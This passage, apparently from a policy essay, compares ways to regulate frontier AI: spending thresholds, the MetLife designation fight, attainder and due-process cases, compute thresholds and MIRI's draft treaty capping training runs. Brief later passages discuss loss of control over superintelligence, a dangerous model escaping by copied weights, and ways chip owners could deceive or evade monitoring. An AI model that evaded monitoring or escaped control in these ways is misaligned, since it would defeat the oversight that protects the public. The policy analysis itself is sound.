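A test of revenue alone misclassifies all three companies if the small laboratory's model is dangerous. A test of AI spending classifies Larch and the supermarket correctly, which largely resolves the objections about staff numbers and other industries. Bommasani and colleagues warn against customary business measures that ignore what is specific to AI, so they needn't reject a test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The state laws do not apply to the supermarket because it has trained no large model.

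Rules for the largest developers don't cover small laboratories. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this may be the more serious objection to their proposal. They reply that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, such rules will no longer be enough, but society will still need them because the most advanced models will still pose their own dangers. They admit that they have no very good answer for developers behind the frontier. They suggest a separate law if only a manageable number of smaller firms build the risky systems, and heavy spending to make essential infrastructure harder to attack.

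Bommasani and colleagues would choose the criteria for regulating developers according to the rule's purpose. Staff numbers or revenue make sense if the aim is to shelter start-ups. A rule meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should be based on how models perform in tests for that ability, and one meant to prevent widespread disruption should be based on how many people or businesses depend on the model. They would use training compute, if at all, as a cheap first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. They concede that experts have yet to agree which tests of risk are trustworthy, and that developers who publish their weights may not know how many people use the model.

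They also ask whether outsiders can check the fact that triggers a rule. New York's experience with an earlier AI law suggested to them that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. Private companies need not publish detailed accounts, so a regulator applying a test of AI spending would need the power to inspect the books of companies that say they are below the threshold.

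### The insurer that fought its designation

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of regulating companies is finance, where American law selects companies for closer supervision in two ways. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets come under it automatically. Other financial companies, such as insurers, come under it only if a committee of regulators chooses them by name. Congress created this committee, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, two years after the government rescued the insurer AIG.

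The council can designate a company before any harm occurs if the company's financial distress, or its size and mix of activities, "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability (council notice, Federal Register, 2026). At least two thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council. The Federal Reserve then supervises the company and sets standards for areas such as risk management and how much cash it must keep available.

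The council designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. Only MetLife sued, as Paul, Weiss (2016) noted. MetLife, the country's largest life insurer, argued in January 2015 that the council had relied on guesswork, fixated on its size and judged an insurer by standards meant for banks, Courthouse News reported.

Much of the case was about probability. The council had considered what would happen to the financial system if MetLife got into serious trouble, but not how vulnerable MetLife was to such trouble. FSOC (2015) argued in its brief that it didn't have to analyse that vulnerability or compare the costs and benefits of designation, and that the judge should defer to its choice of which risks to assess.

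Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for MetLife on 30 March 2016. She found that the council had defined the key phrases of the statute in its own guidance years earlier and then failed to apply two of those definitions (Collyer, 2016, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*). The council could change its approach if it explained why, but it insisted that nothing had changed. One departure from its guidance was that it did not study MetLife's vulnerability. Collyer called the process "fatally flawed" (Insurance Journal, 2016, *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal*).

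Her other ground was that the council had deliberately left out cost. According to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that the council cannot show a designation is reasonable without knowing its cost, because it cannot otherwise tell whether the designation will do significantly more harm than good.

An official who designated an AI developer because its models could cause mass deaths would be open to the same attack, having shown how bad the harm might be but not how likely it is, which is what AI experts disagree about most. But the complaint about vulnerability succeeded because the council had promised in its guidance to assess vulnerability, and a new AI agency need not make that promise. The complaint about cost would be harder to avoid, although one district court's decision does not bind other judges.

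A threshold fixed in a statute largely avoids the problem. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold, as under the $250 billion threshold for banks, nobody has to prove that a particular company is dangerous. The drawback is that a fixed threshold puts the same duties on careful and reckless developers, whereas designation could distinguish between them.

### Companies or activities?

The government appealed, but the council dropped the appeal after a change of administration, so no higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. The council itself withdrew the other three designations. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026), the council's guidance on when to designate has since changed with the party in power.

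The first guidance, from 2012, concentrated on individual companies. Critics objected that competitors outside the system could keep selling the same products without the extra costs. In 2019 the council decided to look first at risky activities across the whole market and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would designate a company only if that failed, the benefits justified the costs, and it had assessed how likely the company was to get into distress. In 2023 the council removed all three conditions so that it could respond to a threat wherever it came from. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring them.

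The 2026 proposal adds a step before a full investigation. After a preliminary review, the council would tell the company or its regulators what they could do to remove the threat, and would expect them to deal with material risks within 180 days. It would move to a full investigation only if they failed. The proposal also qualifies the test of likelihood by requiring the council only to examine what might cause distress, not to find that distress was reasonably likely, since the failure of financial companies is hard to predict. An AI regulator could borrow both ideas. For instance, it could give a developer with poor security six months to fix it before any designation, although that may be too long if the danger is a model already in use.

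Companies that might face designation tend to prefer rules on activities. The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and said it had long argued for this approach. Its members have an interest in the outcome, but the point about competition is sound. If automated AI research is dangerous at a company that spends $1.1 billion a year, it is also dangerous at one that spends $900 million.

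Starting with activities is harder in AI than in finance, however. The financial council can refer a risky practice to the agencies that regulate banking, securities or commodities, which usually know more about the companies than it does. Where a financial activity has no regulator, the proposal leaves the council to consider recommending legislation to Congress. AI development has no comparable set of agencies, so a federal AI council would often be in that position. The 2019 guidance itself gave products outside any regulator's authority as an example of when designating a company might be right. By that reasoning, the lack of an AI regulator is an argument for restricting the organisation, at least until Congress creates one.

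The council has barely used its power for a decade. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, though its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had selected no company for designation. Other committees watched for risks in the meantime, and the auditors found no fault with the council's efforts to carry out its duties. Still, the council designated no company in the first eight months under the looser rules of 2023. A power that depends on officials choosing to single out a company can go unused even when the guidance makes it easier to use.

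The 2026 proposal is not yet final. The council was still working on it in July, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). When it met again on 29 September, the only votes listed in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026) were on its budget and the minutes of the last meeting. The 2023 guidance therefore remained in place, and none of the four companies was still designated.

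## Is it fair to single out organisations?

The financial council chose its four companies by name. Legislators setting a spending threshold would also know in advance which five to ten AI developers it would cover, although it looks fairer because it applies to any company that crosses it. They could even pick a figure that only one unpopular company exceeds. Critics can therefore object that law should be general. When a rule applies to everybody, legislators have a reason to keep it bearable because it also applies to companies they like, and that protection weakens as the rule covers fewer companies.

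### Laws that name a company

The United States Constitution forbids bills of attainder, an extreme case of singling people out. These were originally acts of the British Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. American courts have long extended the ban to lesser punishments, such as banishment, confiscation of property and exclusion from a profession. A law breaks the ban if it both picks out particular people and punishes them.

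Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based cybersecurity company, relied on this ban after it lost the American government as a customer. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky's software within 90 days, fearing that Russia could use it to get into government computers. Congress then barred every federal agency from using any Kaspersky product. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that no court had ever ruled against it, and that officials had testified that they had no conclusive evidence it had ever helped anyone breach a government system.

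The law plainly singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the law was a punishment. Courts consider whether a law resembles past punishments, whether its burden reasonably serves another purpose, and whether legislators meant to punish. The second question usually matters most. A law can survive even if it is harsher than necessary, unless the burden is so disproportionate that the stated purpose looks like a pretext. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, found that Congress had simply removed a security risk. Everyone else could still buy the software, and Congress did not have to wait for a threat to do provable harm. Other cybersecurity companies also operated in Russia, but experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky.

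The TikTok law of 2024 went further by making it unlawful to distribute or maintain the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok could therefore lose all its American users, not just one customer. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2024), still found no punishment, because ByteDance could sell the platform and TikTok could return to the American market whenever it did. The judges compared the law to ordinary rules that keep companies out of a line of business. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) but considered only freedom of speech, so only the appeals court ruled on attainder.

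By these standards, a law that made Larch and every other developer above $1 billion file reports and hire auditors would clearly not be a punishment. A law that suspended Larch by name until it secured its model weights would resemble the TikTok law, because Larch could end the suspension by fixing the problem. A permanent ban on Larch's AI research would be easier to attack, particularly if Congress passed it after Larch had criticised the government. Even then, Larch might lose its challenge. Tatel reasoned that being branded disloyal hurts people, who have neighbours and families, in a way it cannot hurt a company, for which reputation is a commercial asset. But he left open the possibility that a law could go far enough to count as punishing a company.

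Both cases concerned control by a foreign government, so they are an uncertain guide to what Congress may do to an American developer only because its models are powerful. The Supreme Court warned that its TikTok opinion should be read narrowly, SCOTUSblog reported. The ban on attainder applies to punishment by legislatures, so it fits an order from a cabinet secretary poorly. Anthropic still included an attainder claim when it sued over its designation by the Pentagon, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*.

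The two statutes suggest how a legislature that must act urgently against one company can answer the objection about generality. Congress included in the TikTok statute a procedure for other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. It accompanied the Kaspersky ban with an order to review how agencies remove other suspect products. In both cases the judges took this as a sign that Congress was addressing a danger rather than persecuting a company. A law against one AI developer could likewise state a criterion that would apply to other developers.

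### Equal treatment and a fair hearing

Larch might also complain that a rival with worse security escapes the rules because it spends only $900 million. A court would probably reject this complaint. Under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, judges closely scrutinise distinctions based on characteristics such as race or sex, but they uphold an economic distinction if they can think of any legitimate reason for it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI restrictions might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) consider it highly unlikely that a court would overturn the refusal or withdrawal of an AI licence on equal protection grounds.

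There is an exception for a "class of one". The village of Willowbrook refused to connect a homeowner named Olech to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot easement (a right to use a strip of her land), though it had asked her neighbours for only 15. The Supreme Court held that one person can bring an equal-protection claim if the government deliberately treated her differently from others in her position without a rational basis. Mark and Scher therefore advise regulators who turn down one developer more often than others to document what that developer did wrong.

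Passing such a lenient test is weak evidence that a rule is fair. The $900 million rival does get an advantage, and the best reply is that any threshold produces such cases and that lawmakers can reduce the advantage by phasing duties in. The D.C. Circuit applied a stricter test in TikTok's case because the law burdened a single publisher. It required that the difference in treatment actually serve an appropriate government interest, and it found one in the risks that China would collect Americans' data through TikTok and secretly manipulate what they saw.

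Singling out a company can also make it pay for safety that benefits everyone. TikTok argued that the law had taken its property without compensation. The court disagreed because TikTok could still sell its code, user base and brand. A developer that had to shelve one model would keep its chips, staff and older models, so it would struggle to show a total loss. But Mark and Scher warn that the government might owe compensation for money a developer had already spent on a model.

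Due process, the right to fair procedure, generally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. How much procedure a court requires depends on what the company stands to lose, how likely the government is to make a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would burden the government. But the company must first have a legitimate claim to what it is losing. David Roth taught at a Wisconsin university on a one-year contract. The university didn't renew it, and the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing because the contract had promised him nothing beyond the year. Mark and Scher conclude from this that AI licences should lapse unless renewed, so that developers do not acquire an indefinite entitlement. That would help the government in court but give developers less protection. Larch could spend $1 billion relying on a licence, and the government could then decline to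 renew it without explaining why.

Withdrawing a licence before it expires is harder. Georgia used to suspend the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages, without first considering whether they might be at fault. The Supreme Court required a hearing on that question before the suspension. Mark and Scher think an AI developer might similarly be entitled to a hearing on its conduct before losing a licence. They also expect courts to let the government act before a hearing in an emergency, as judges have when officials seized diseased food. But the government would need evidence of the emergency. In *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* (March 2026), a federal judge found that the government had likely violated due process by designating Anthropic without notice or a chance to respond.

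Congress has more freedom than officials do to single out a company. When TikTok objected that Congress had made no findings to justify the law, the D.C. Circuit replied that a legislature need not compile the kind of record that an agency must. MetLife won because the financial council had reasoned badly. A company that Congress names in a statute cannot win that way, so the most direct way of singling out a company may also require the least explanation. TikTok still had plenty of chances to make its case, since officials negotiated with it for more than two years.

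### Suspicion without an accusation

Societies often restrict whole occupations because the work is dangerous, without implying anything about the character of the people who do it. Every doctor needs a licence, including those who would never harm a patient. Mark and Scher compare AI with aviation, where a manufacturer needs one approval for an aircraft's design and another to produce copies of it, and with nuclear power, where a company needs permission both to build a reactor and to run it. A rule for large AI developers could work the same way, though a careful developer may resent being treated as dangerous because it is big.

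A licensing rule can still amount to an accusation against those it excludes. Tatel recalls that after the Civil War the Supreme Court struck down laws that kept Confederate sympathisers from working as priests or lawyers, but in 1898 it let New York bar convicted felons from practising medicine. He offers no formula to separate these cases. A plausible explanation is that a criminal record affects whether patients can trust a doctor, while a lawyer's past loyalties have little to do with how well he would draft a will. Similarly, a history of stolen weights or concealed test results is relevant to whether an AI company should train dangerous models, but its executives' politics are not.

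The comparison with doctors is imperfect because doctors need a licence whether they work in a village or a large hospital, whereas a spending threshold exempts small laboratories. Size is a fair criterion only if it is good evidence of what a company does. By that standard, AI spending is a fairer test than revenue alone, which would also cover a large supermarket chain.

The fairness objection is stronger when a restriction depends on who owns a company, because good behaviour may not lift it. The American government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, though it pointed to the actions of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in other countries. TikTok offered to let Oracle inspect its source code and to let the government shut the platform down temporarily. Officials refused, mainly because they would still have had to trust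 ByteDance. A developer that has to meet a security standard is in a better position because it can comply without changing owners.

### Who would gain from the power?

Established practitioners have also used licensing to keep newcomers out. AI rules could have the same effect because many compliance costs do not depend on a developer's size. If reports and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 1.3% of Larch's research budget but a quarter of the budget of a laboratory that spends $80 million.

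A high threshold exempts the laboratory, so Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to reduce the pressure that regulation puts on a market to concentrate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that thresholds for models gradually extend to smaller firms as models that were once at the frontier become ordinary. Spending thresholds can also extend to smaller firms if budgets grow and legislators do not update the figure. The costs also begin just as a challenger grows large enough to compete with the leaders. A cost of $20 million is unlikely to stop a company with a $1 billion budget from competing, but a licence that officials could delay or refuse might. The risk of entrenching the leaders therefore depends more on what the rules require than on what triggers them.

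Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to prevent. Ten companies with billions at stake can organise more easily than millions of people who each bear a small part of the risk. The companies also know the most about what advanced AI can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the public relies on large developers for this information, and expect this to continue even under strict regulation.

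Ball argues against a single regulator. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Capturing one body would then not be enough to weaken oversight of the whole industry. But developers that can choose their overseer have a reason to pick a lenient one, and Ball includes safeguards against this. The scheme would also not cover developers that preferred to face the lawsuits. The risk of capture applies to rules on training runs as much as to rules on organisations, since an agency that approved training runs would depend on the same few companies for its expertise.

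A government might also use the power against companies it dislikes. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported one such finding in August 2026. A month later, however, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. A fixed threshold makes this abuse harder, because an official cannot apply it to one company and exempt a rival with the same budget. But officials still decide whom to inspect first and which breaches to pursue, and among ten companies it is hard to tell whether those choices reflect a grudge or a sensible priority.

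### Who agreed to the risk, and who to the restriction?

A developer can object that it never agreed to the restriction, but the people its models might endanger never agreed to the risk either. Larch's customers accept its terms of service, but if one of them attacks a hospital, the patients there have not accepted those terms. Nor can anyone avoid an engineered virus by not buying the product that helped to make it. Yet if every risky training run needed everyone's consent, any one person could stop it. Nozick faced the same difficulty with mines and railways.

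Democracies usually resolve this by letting elected representatives decide for everyone. In a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit case, Chief Judge Srinivasan stressed that large majorities from both parties, and two successive presidents, had judged it necessary to end Chinese control of TikTok. An official who acts alone has a weaker claim to speak for the public. In June 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest AI model, with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

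People in other countries have no say in a vote in Congress, though they would share in a catastrophe and might also lose access to a useful model. A vote also doesn't make every target fair, since Parliament voted for bills of attainder, which punished particular people without trial.

### When is it fair to restrict only one developer?

Entrenchment, capture and unfairness near the threshold are problems for every organisation-level rule, however neutral its wording. Lawmakers can limit them by setting a high threshold and light duties, but they become more serious the closer the duties come to requiring a licence that officials may refuse. The lack of foreign consent is an objection to any national rule, but it applies equally to a national decision to leave developers alone.

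The objections about punishment, missing hearings and political revenge have little force against a published threshold with modest duties. They are much stronger against a statute that names one developer, and strongest against an official's discretionary order, which can lack both a general rule and a legislature's approval. But a fixed rule isn't always fairer. If only Larch has a model that can attack hospitals unaided, suspending all ten frontier developers would burden nine that pose no such danger. An order against Larch alone could then be justified, provided the reason is the model's ability, the same reason would apply to any rival that built a model with that ability, and Larch can get the order lifted by removing the danger.

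## How does restricting a training run work?

A rule about training runs avoids some of the trouble of choosing which companies to restrict, because it applies to anyone who plans a run above a certain size. The developer estimates how much compute the run will take and compares the estimate with a threshold in the law. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the government, wait for approval or give up the run, depending on how strict the law is.

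### Estimating compute in advance

For most language models, the number of operations is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text the model learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out a correction. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

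6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American states use. The developer would have to train a model of the same size on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, about 9,400 H100s would finish the example run in 90 days. The European Commission (2025) covers both methods in an annex to its guidelines for AI developers.

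Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that developers already estimate how much compute a training run will need, because a large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. Outsiders can also check the figure, since a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer is using and for how long, without seeing the model or the data.

A law also has to define which operations count. The EU's AI Act counts all those used to improve the model before release, including for fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and producing artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They found that fine-tuning usually added about 1% more operations, and at most 14% for any large model that they knew of. An extra 14% would raise the example to only 4.1 × 10^25, but reinforcement learning has become a bigger part of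 training since they wrote.

### What three laws attached to the number

| | Threshold in operations | Main duties above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
| **US executive order of October 2023** | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA | Notify the government of planned runs, report how the weights are protected, share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
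| **California's SB 1047** | 10^26, if the compute also cost over $100 million | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care against catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |

None of the three capped the size of a training run or made developers ask permission to start one.

The EU act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The developer can present evidence against this. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category, for example because it has very many users.

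The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer can expect to meet it as early as the planning stage, because developers reserve their chips well ahead. If Larch decides in November to go ahead with its March run of 3 × 10^26 operations, it has to send the notice about three months before training starts, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer before starting.

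The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). So a training run brings the developer under the act, but the Commission's strongest power is to restrict the model's release. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may also cover models that a company never releases. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

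The threshold is becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass it within months. Article 51 of the act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change. Heim and Koessler read the act as covering the most advanced models at any given time, which would require the threshold to change as the frontier advances.

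The American order set its general threshold above the size of models that existed at the time. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model that large. President Biden had issued the order without Congress, so President Trump could revoke it alone, and did so on taking office.

SB 1047 began with only a compute threshold. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues record in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the final version added the $100 million cost test and a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's large model. The bill would have covered such a company if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, using a low rental price for chips, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, the bill would have covered a new model only above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and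 that threshold would have risen as chips became cheaper.

### Should compute decide the outcome?

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but only as a first filter, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to make a model better at prediction, better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while prediction improves gradually, and the harm they do depends on who wants to misuse them and how well society can defend itself.

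They conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. When the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations crosses the EU's threshold, its developer should have to notify officials, secure the weights and test the model's capabilities. If the tests find no dangerous capability, the developer should be able to relax the extra security. If they find, for example, that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, that result should determine which safeguards the law requires.

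Other laws use filters of this kind. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society. This threshold helps officials decide which platforms to examine, though reaching it doesn't show that a platform is harmful. Pistillo and colleagues also describe a compute threshold as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, but Heim is a co-author, so their paper isn't independent support.

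Compute thresholds work less well for specialised models. Software that predicts protein structures, for example, typically needs about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and its abilities depend more on the quality of its data. A threshold low enough to include it could cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for such tools, even though the 2023 order included one for biology.

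A filter also postpones the important decision until there is a model to test. That is reasonable if the developer can keep the model secure in the meantime and officials can act on the results. But a test after training is too late for anyone who thinks that creating some models is itself too dangerous.

### Making developers wait for approval

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a notification requirement could develop into an approval requirement. Developers would first tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do. The safety case would cover the model's expected abilities, the project's security and the plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators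 already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

Suppose Larch applies in November to start its run in March. Officials can check whether thieves could steal the weights, and whether Larch will pause at fixed points to test the unfinished model. The finished model won't exist yet, so officials can't test it, and nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do. A regulator that insisted on proof that the model would be harmless would have to refuse almost every run, so in practice approval would depend mainly on the developer's precautions.

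Belfield would enforce the rule through the shortage of advanced chips. Only developers who accepted oversight could assemble enough of them for a frontier run. Auditors could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to solve it in time might be in use for an undeclared run.

Belfield expects little extra burden, since companies already assess risks when they plan a large run. That is plausible for writing the safety case, but less so for waiting for the regulator's answer. Larch's run would occupy about 78,000 H100s for 90 days. At the $1.80 an hour per chip that Heim and Koessler assume, leaving the chips idle would cost over $3 million a day. Larch could use them for other work while it waited, but a fixed deadline for the answer would matter a great deal to it.

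### A draft treaty that caps training

The most detailed proposal for stopping training runs is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it could be built safely, which might take decades.

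| Planned training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No notice or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report with all code and data, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Prohibited |

The example model would use 36 times as much compute as the main cap allows and 300 times as much as Larch's allows. Some existing models would also exceed both caps, including V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a cap below the 2025 frontier because they expect developers to need less compute for the same abilities by the time any treaty takes effect. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had already passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, but nobody could improve them much through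 further training.

In the middle band, either inspector could refuse a run, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. The coalition's technical staff could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities. They could also make exceptions, even above the main cap, for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. Anyone who broke the limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

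A cap on operations would do little if developers could train in secret, so the draft also controls chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. On 16 H100s at full speed, a run of 10^22 operations takes about a week. A run of 10^24 would take two years, and the example run would take 72 years. A developer with only unmonitored chips would train too slowly to do much harm, unless it could link many small groups together.

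Inspectors at the declared sites would have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. They could use cameras and power measurements, or repeat some of the declared work to check the results. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

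The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build dangerous models below the cap. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across distant sites, and the design of better AI chips. Countries would have to monitor some of this research and ban the rest, which raises separate questions about surveillance and scientific freedom. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

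Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as best guesses and say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also decided against destroying existing chips, so that people could keep using current AI. But a country that left the treaty and kept its chips could resume training quickly. Without any chips or factories, it might need a decade or more.

### Why stop before the model exists?

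Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They prefer setting the limit too low to discovering afterwards that it was too high. Heim and Koessler also consider compute a crude measure, but they would respond by testing the finished model. The two proposals differ over whether a government can still contain a model after a test shows it is dangerous.

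*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) gives the fullest argument that a government could not contain a dangerous model once it had been trained. Barnett helped to write the draft treaty. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government would therefore have to watch far more sites, and far smaller ones, to contain a dangerous model than to prevent its training.

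Deleting the model would not reassure other countries, because nobody can prove that no copies remain. Ordinary training already stores many copies on many chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A model that can do AI research could also undermine the cap itself by helping to find methods that need less compute.

This argument is strong for a model that could cause a catastrophe if a single copy escaped, but much weaker for one that makes ordinary fraud easier, because safeguards and later corrections can still prevent most of that harm. The argument also assumes that tests on the unfinished model would give no useful warning. If the tests did give useful warning, a government could let a run start and then stop it partway, as the draft provides for smaller runs.

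Barnett is asking a broader question, which is how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He describes four ways:

- Chips could spread to so many places that inspectors cannot find them, or owners could learn to deceive the monitoring.
- Better methods could allow dangerous training with less compute, or on many small groups of chips linked over the internet.
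- Someone could train or release a catastrophically dangerous model.
- Politics could prevent restraint, because society had come to depend on AI, companies lobbied against limits or countries refused inspections.

He considers some of these reversible, since a government that refuses inspectors this year may admit them next year. But he thinks it is almost impossible to undo the discovery of a better training method or the release of a dangerous model. Because nobody knows where the points of no return are, he recommends acting early on measures that keep the option open without halting AI development. Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, stop chip factories from spreading to uncooperative countries and make developers report what their models can do.

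The argument is attractive because even someone who opposes a cap today can accept it, much as a person who doesn't expect a fire may install an alarm. But Barnett does not estimate how likely any of the four is, and his measures have drawbacks. For instance, he suggests restricting small buyers' purchases of AI chips, so they would have to rent computing power from large companies instead.

It may already be partly too late to rely on restricting training alone. The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models without checks on how they are used, because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much. Barnett kept that assumption a year later. But if Amodei is right that AI is becoming able to build the next generation of AI, a treaty signed now would also have to control how people use some existing models, a harder task that the draft was meant to avoid.

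### What if other countries carry on?

Foreign developers can continue training under a national limit, which is a common objection to such limits. How much they gain depends on what the limit requires. Notifying officials takes almost no time, so requiring it gives foreign rivals almost no advantage. Getting approval takes longer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company was about six months behind the United States. If each approval delayed an American developer by two months and its rivals had no such delay, three runs would erase that six-month lead. At one or two frontier runs a year, that would take between one and a half and three years, or longer if officials reviewed each run while the developer was still preparing it.

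A national cap would use up the lead much faster. By the same estimate, a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and the pause would then no longer prevent the most advanced models from being developed. Six months could still be useful for a specific task, such as securing weights against theft. But a cap in one country would not prevent superintelligence unless other countries followed.

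Whether it would be a disaster for a country to fall behind in AI depends on which danger is greatest. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will lose control of superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters which country builds it. But if the main danger is that a hostile government will use advanced AI to dominate others, a unilateral cap on training could bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent. People with either fear might support a treaty, but only if it actually constrained the other side.

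National laws have some influence abroad. The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that want European customers, but a laboratory that sells nothing in Europe can ignore them. Governments have more influence through chips. Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check each country's AI regulation, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass. He points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Under his plan, frontier training could continue with oversight, so countries would give up less by joining than they would under MIRI's draft.

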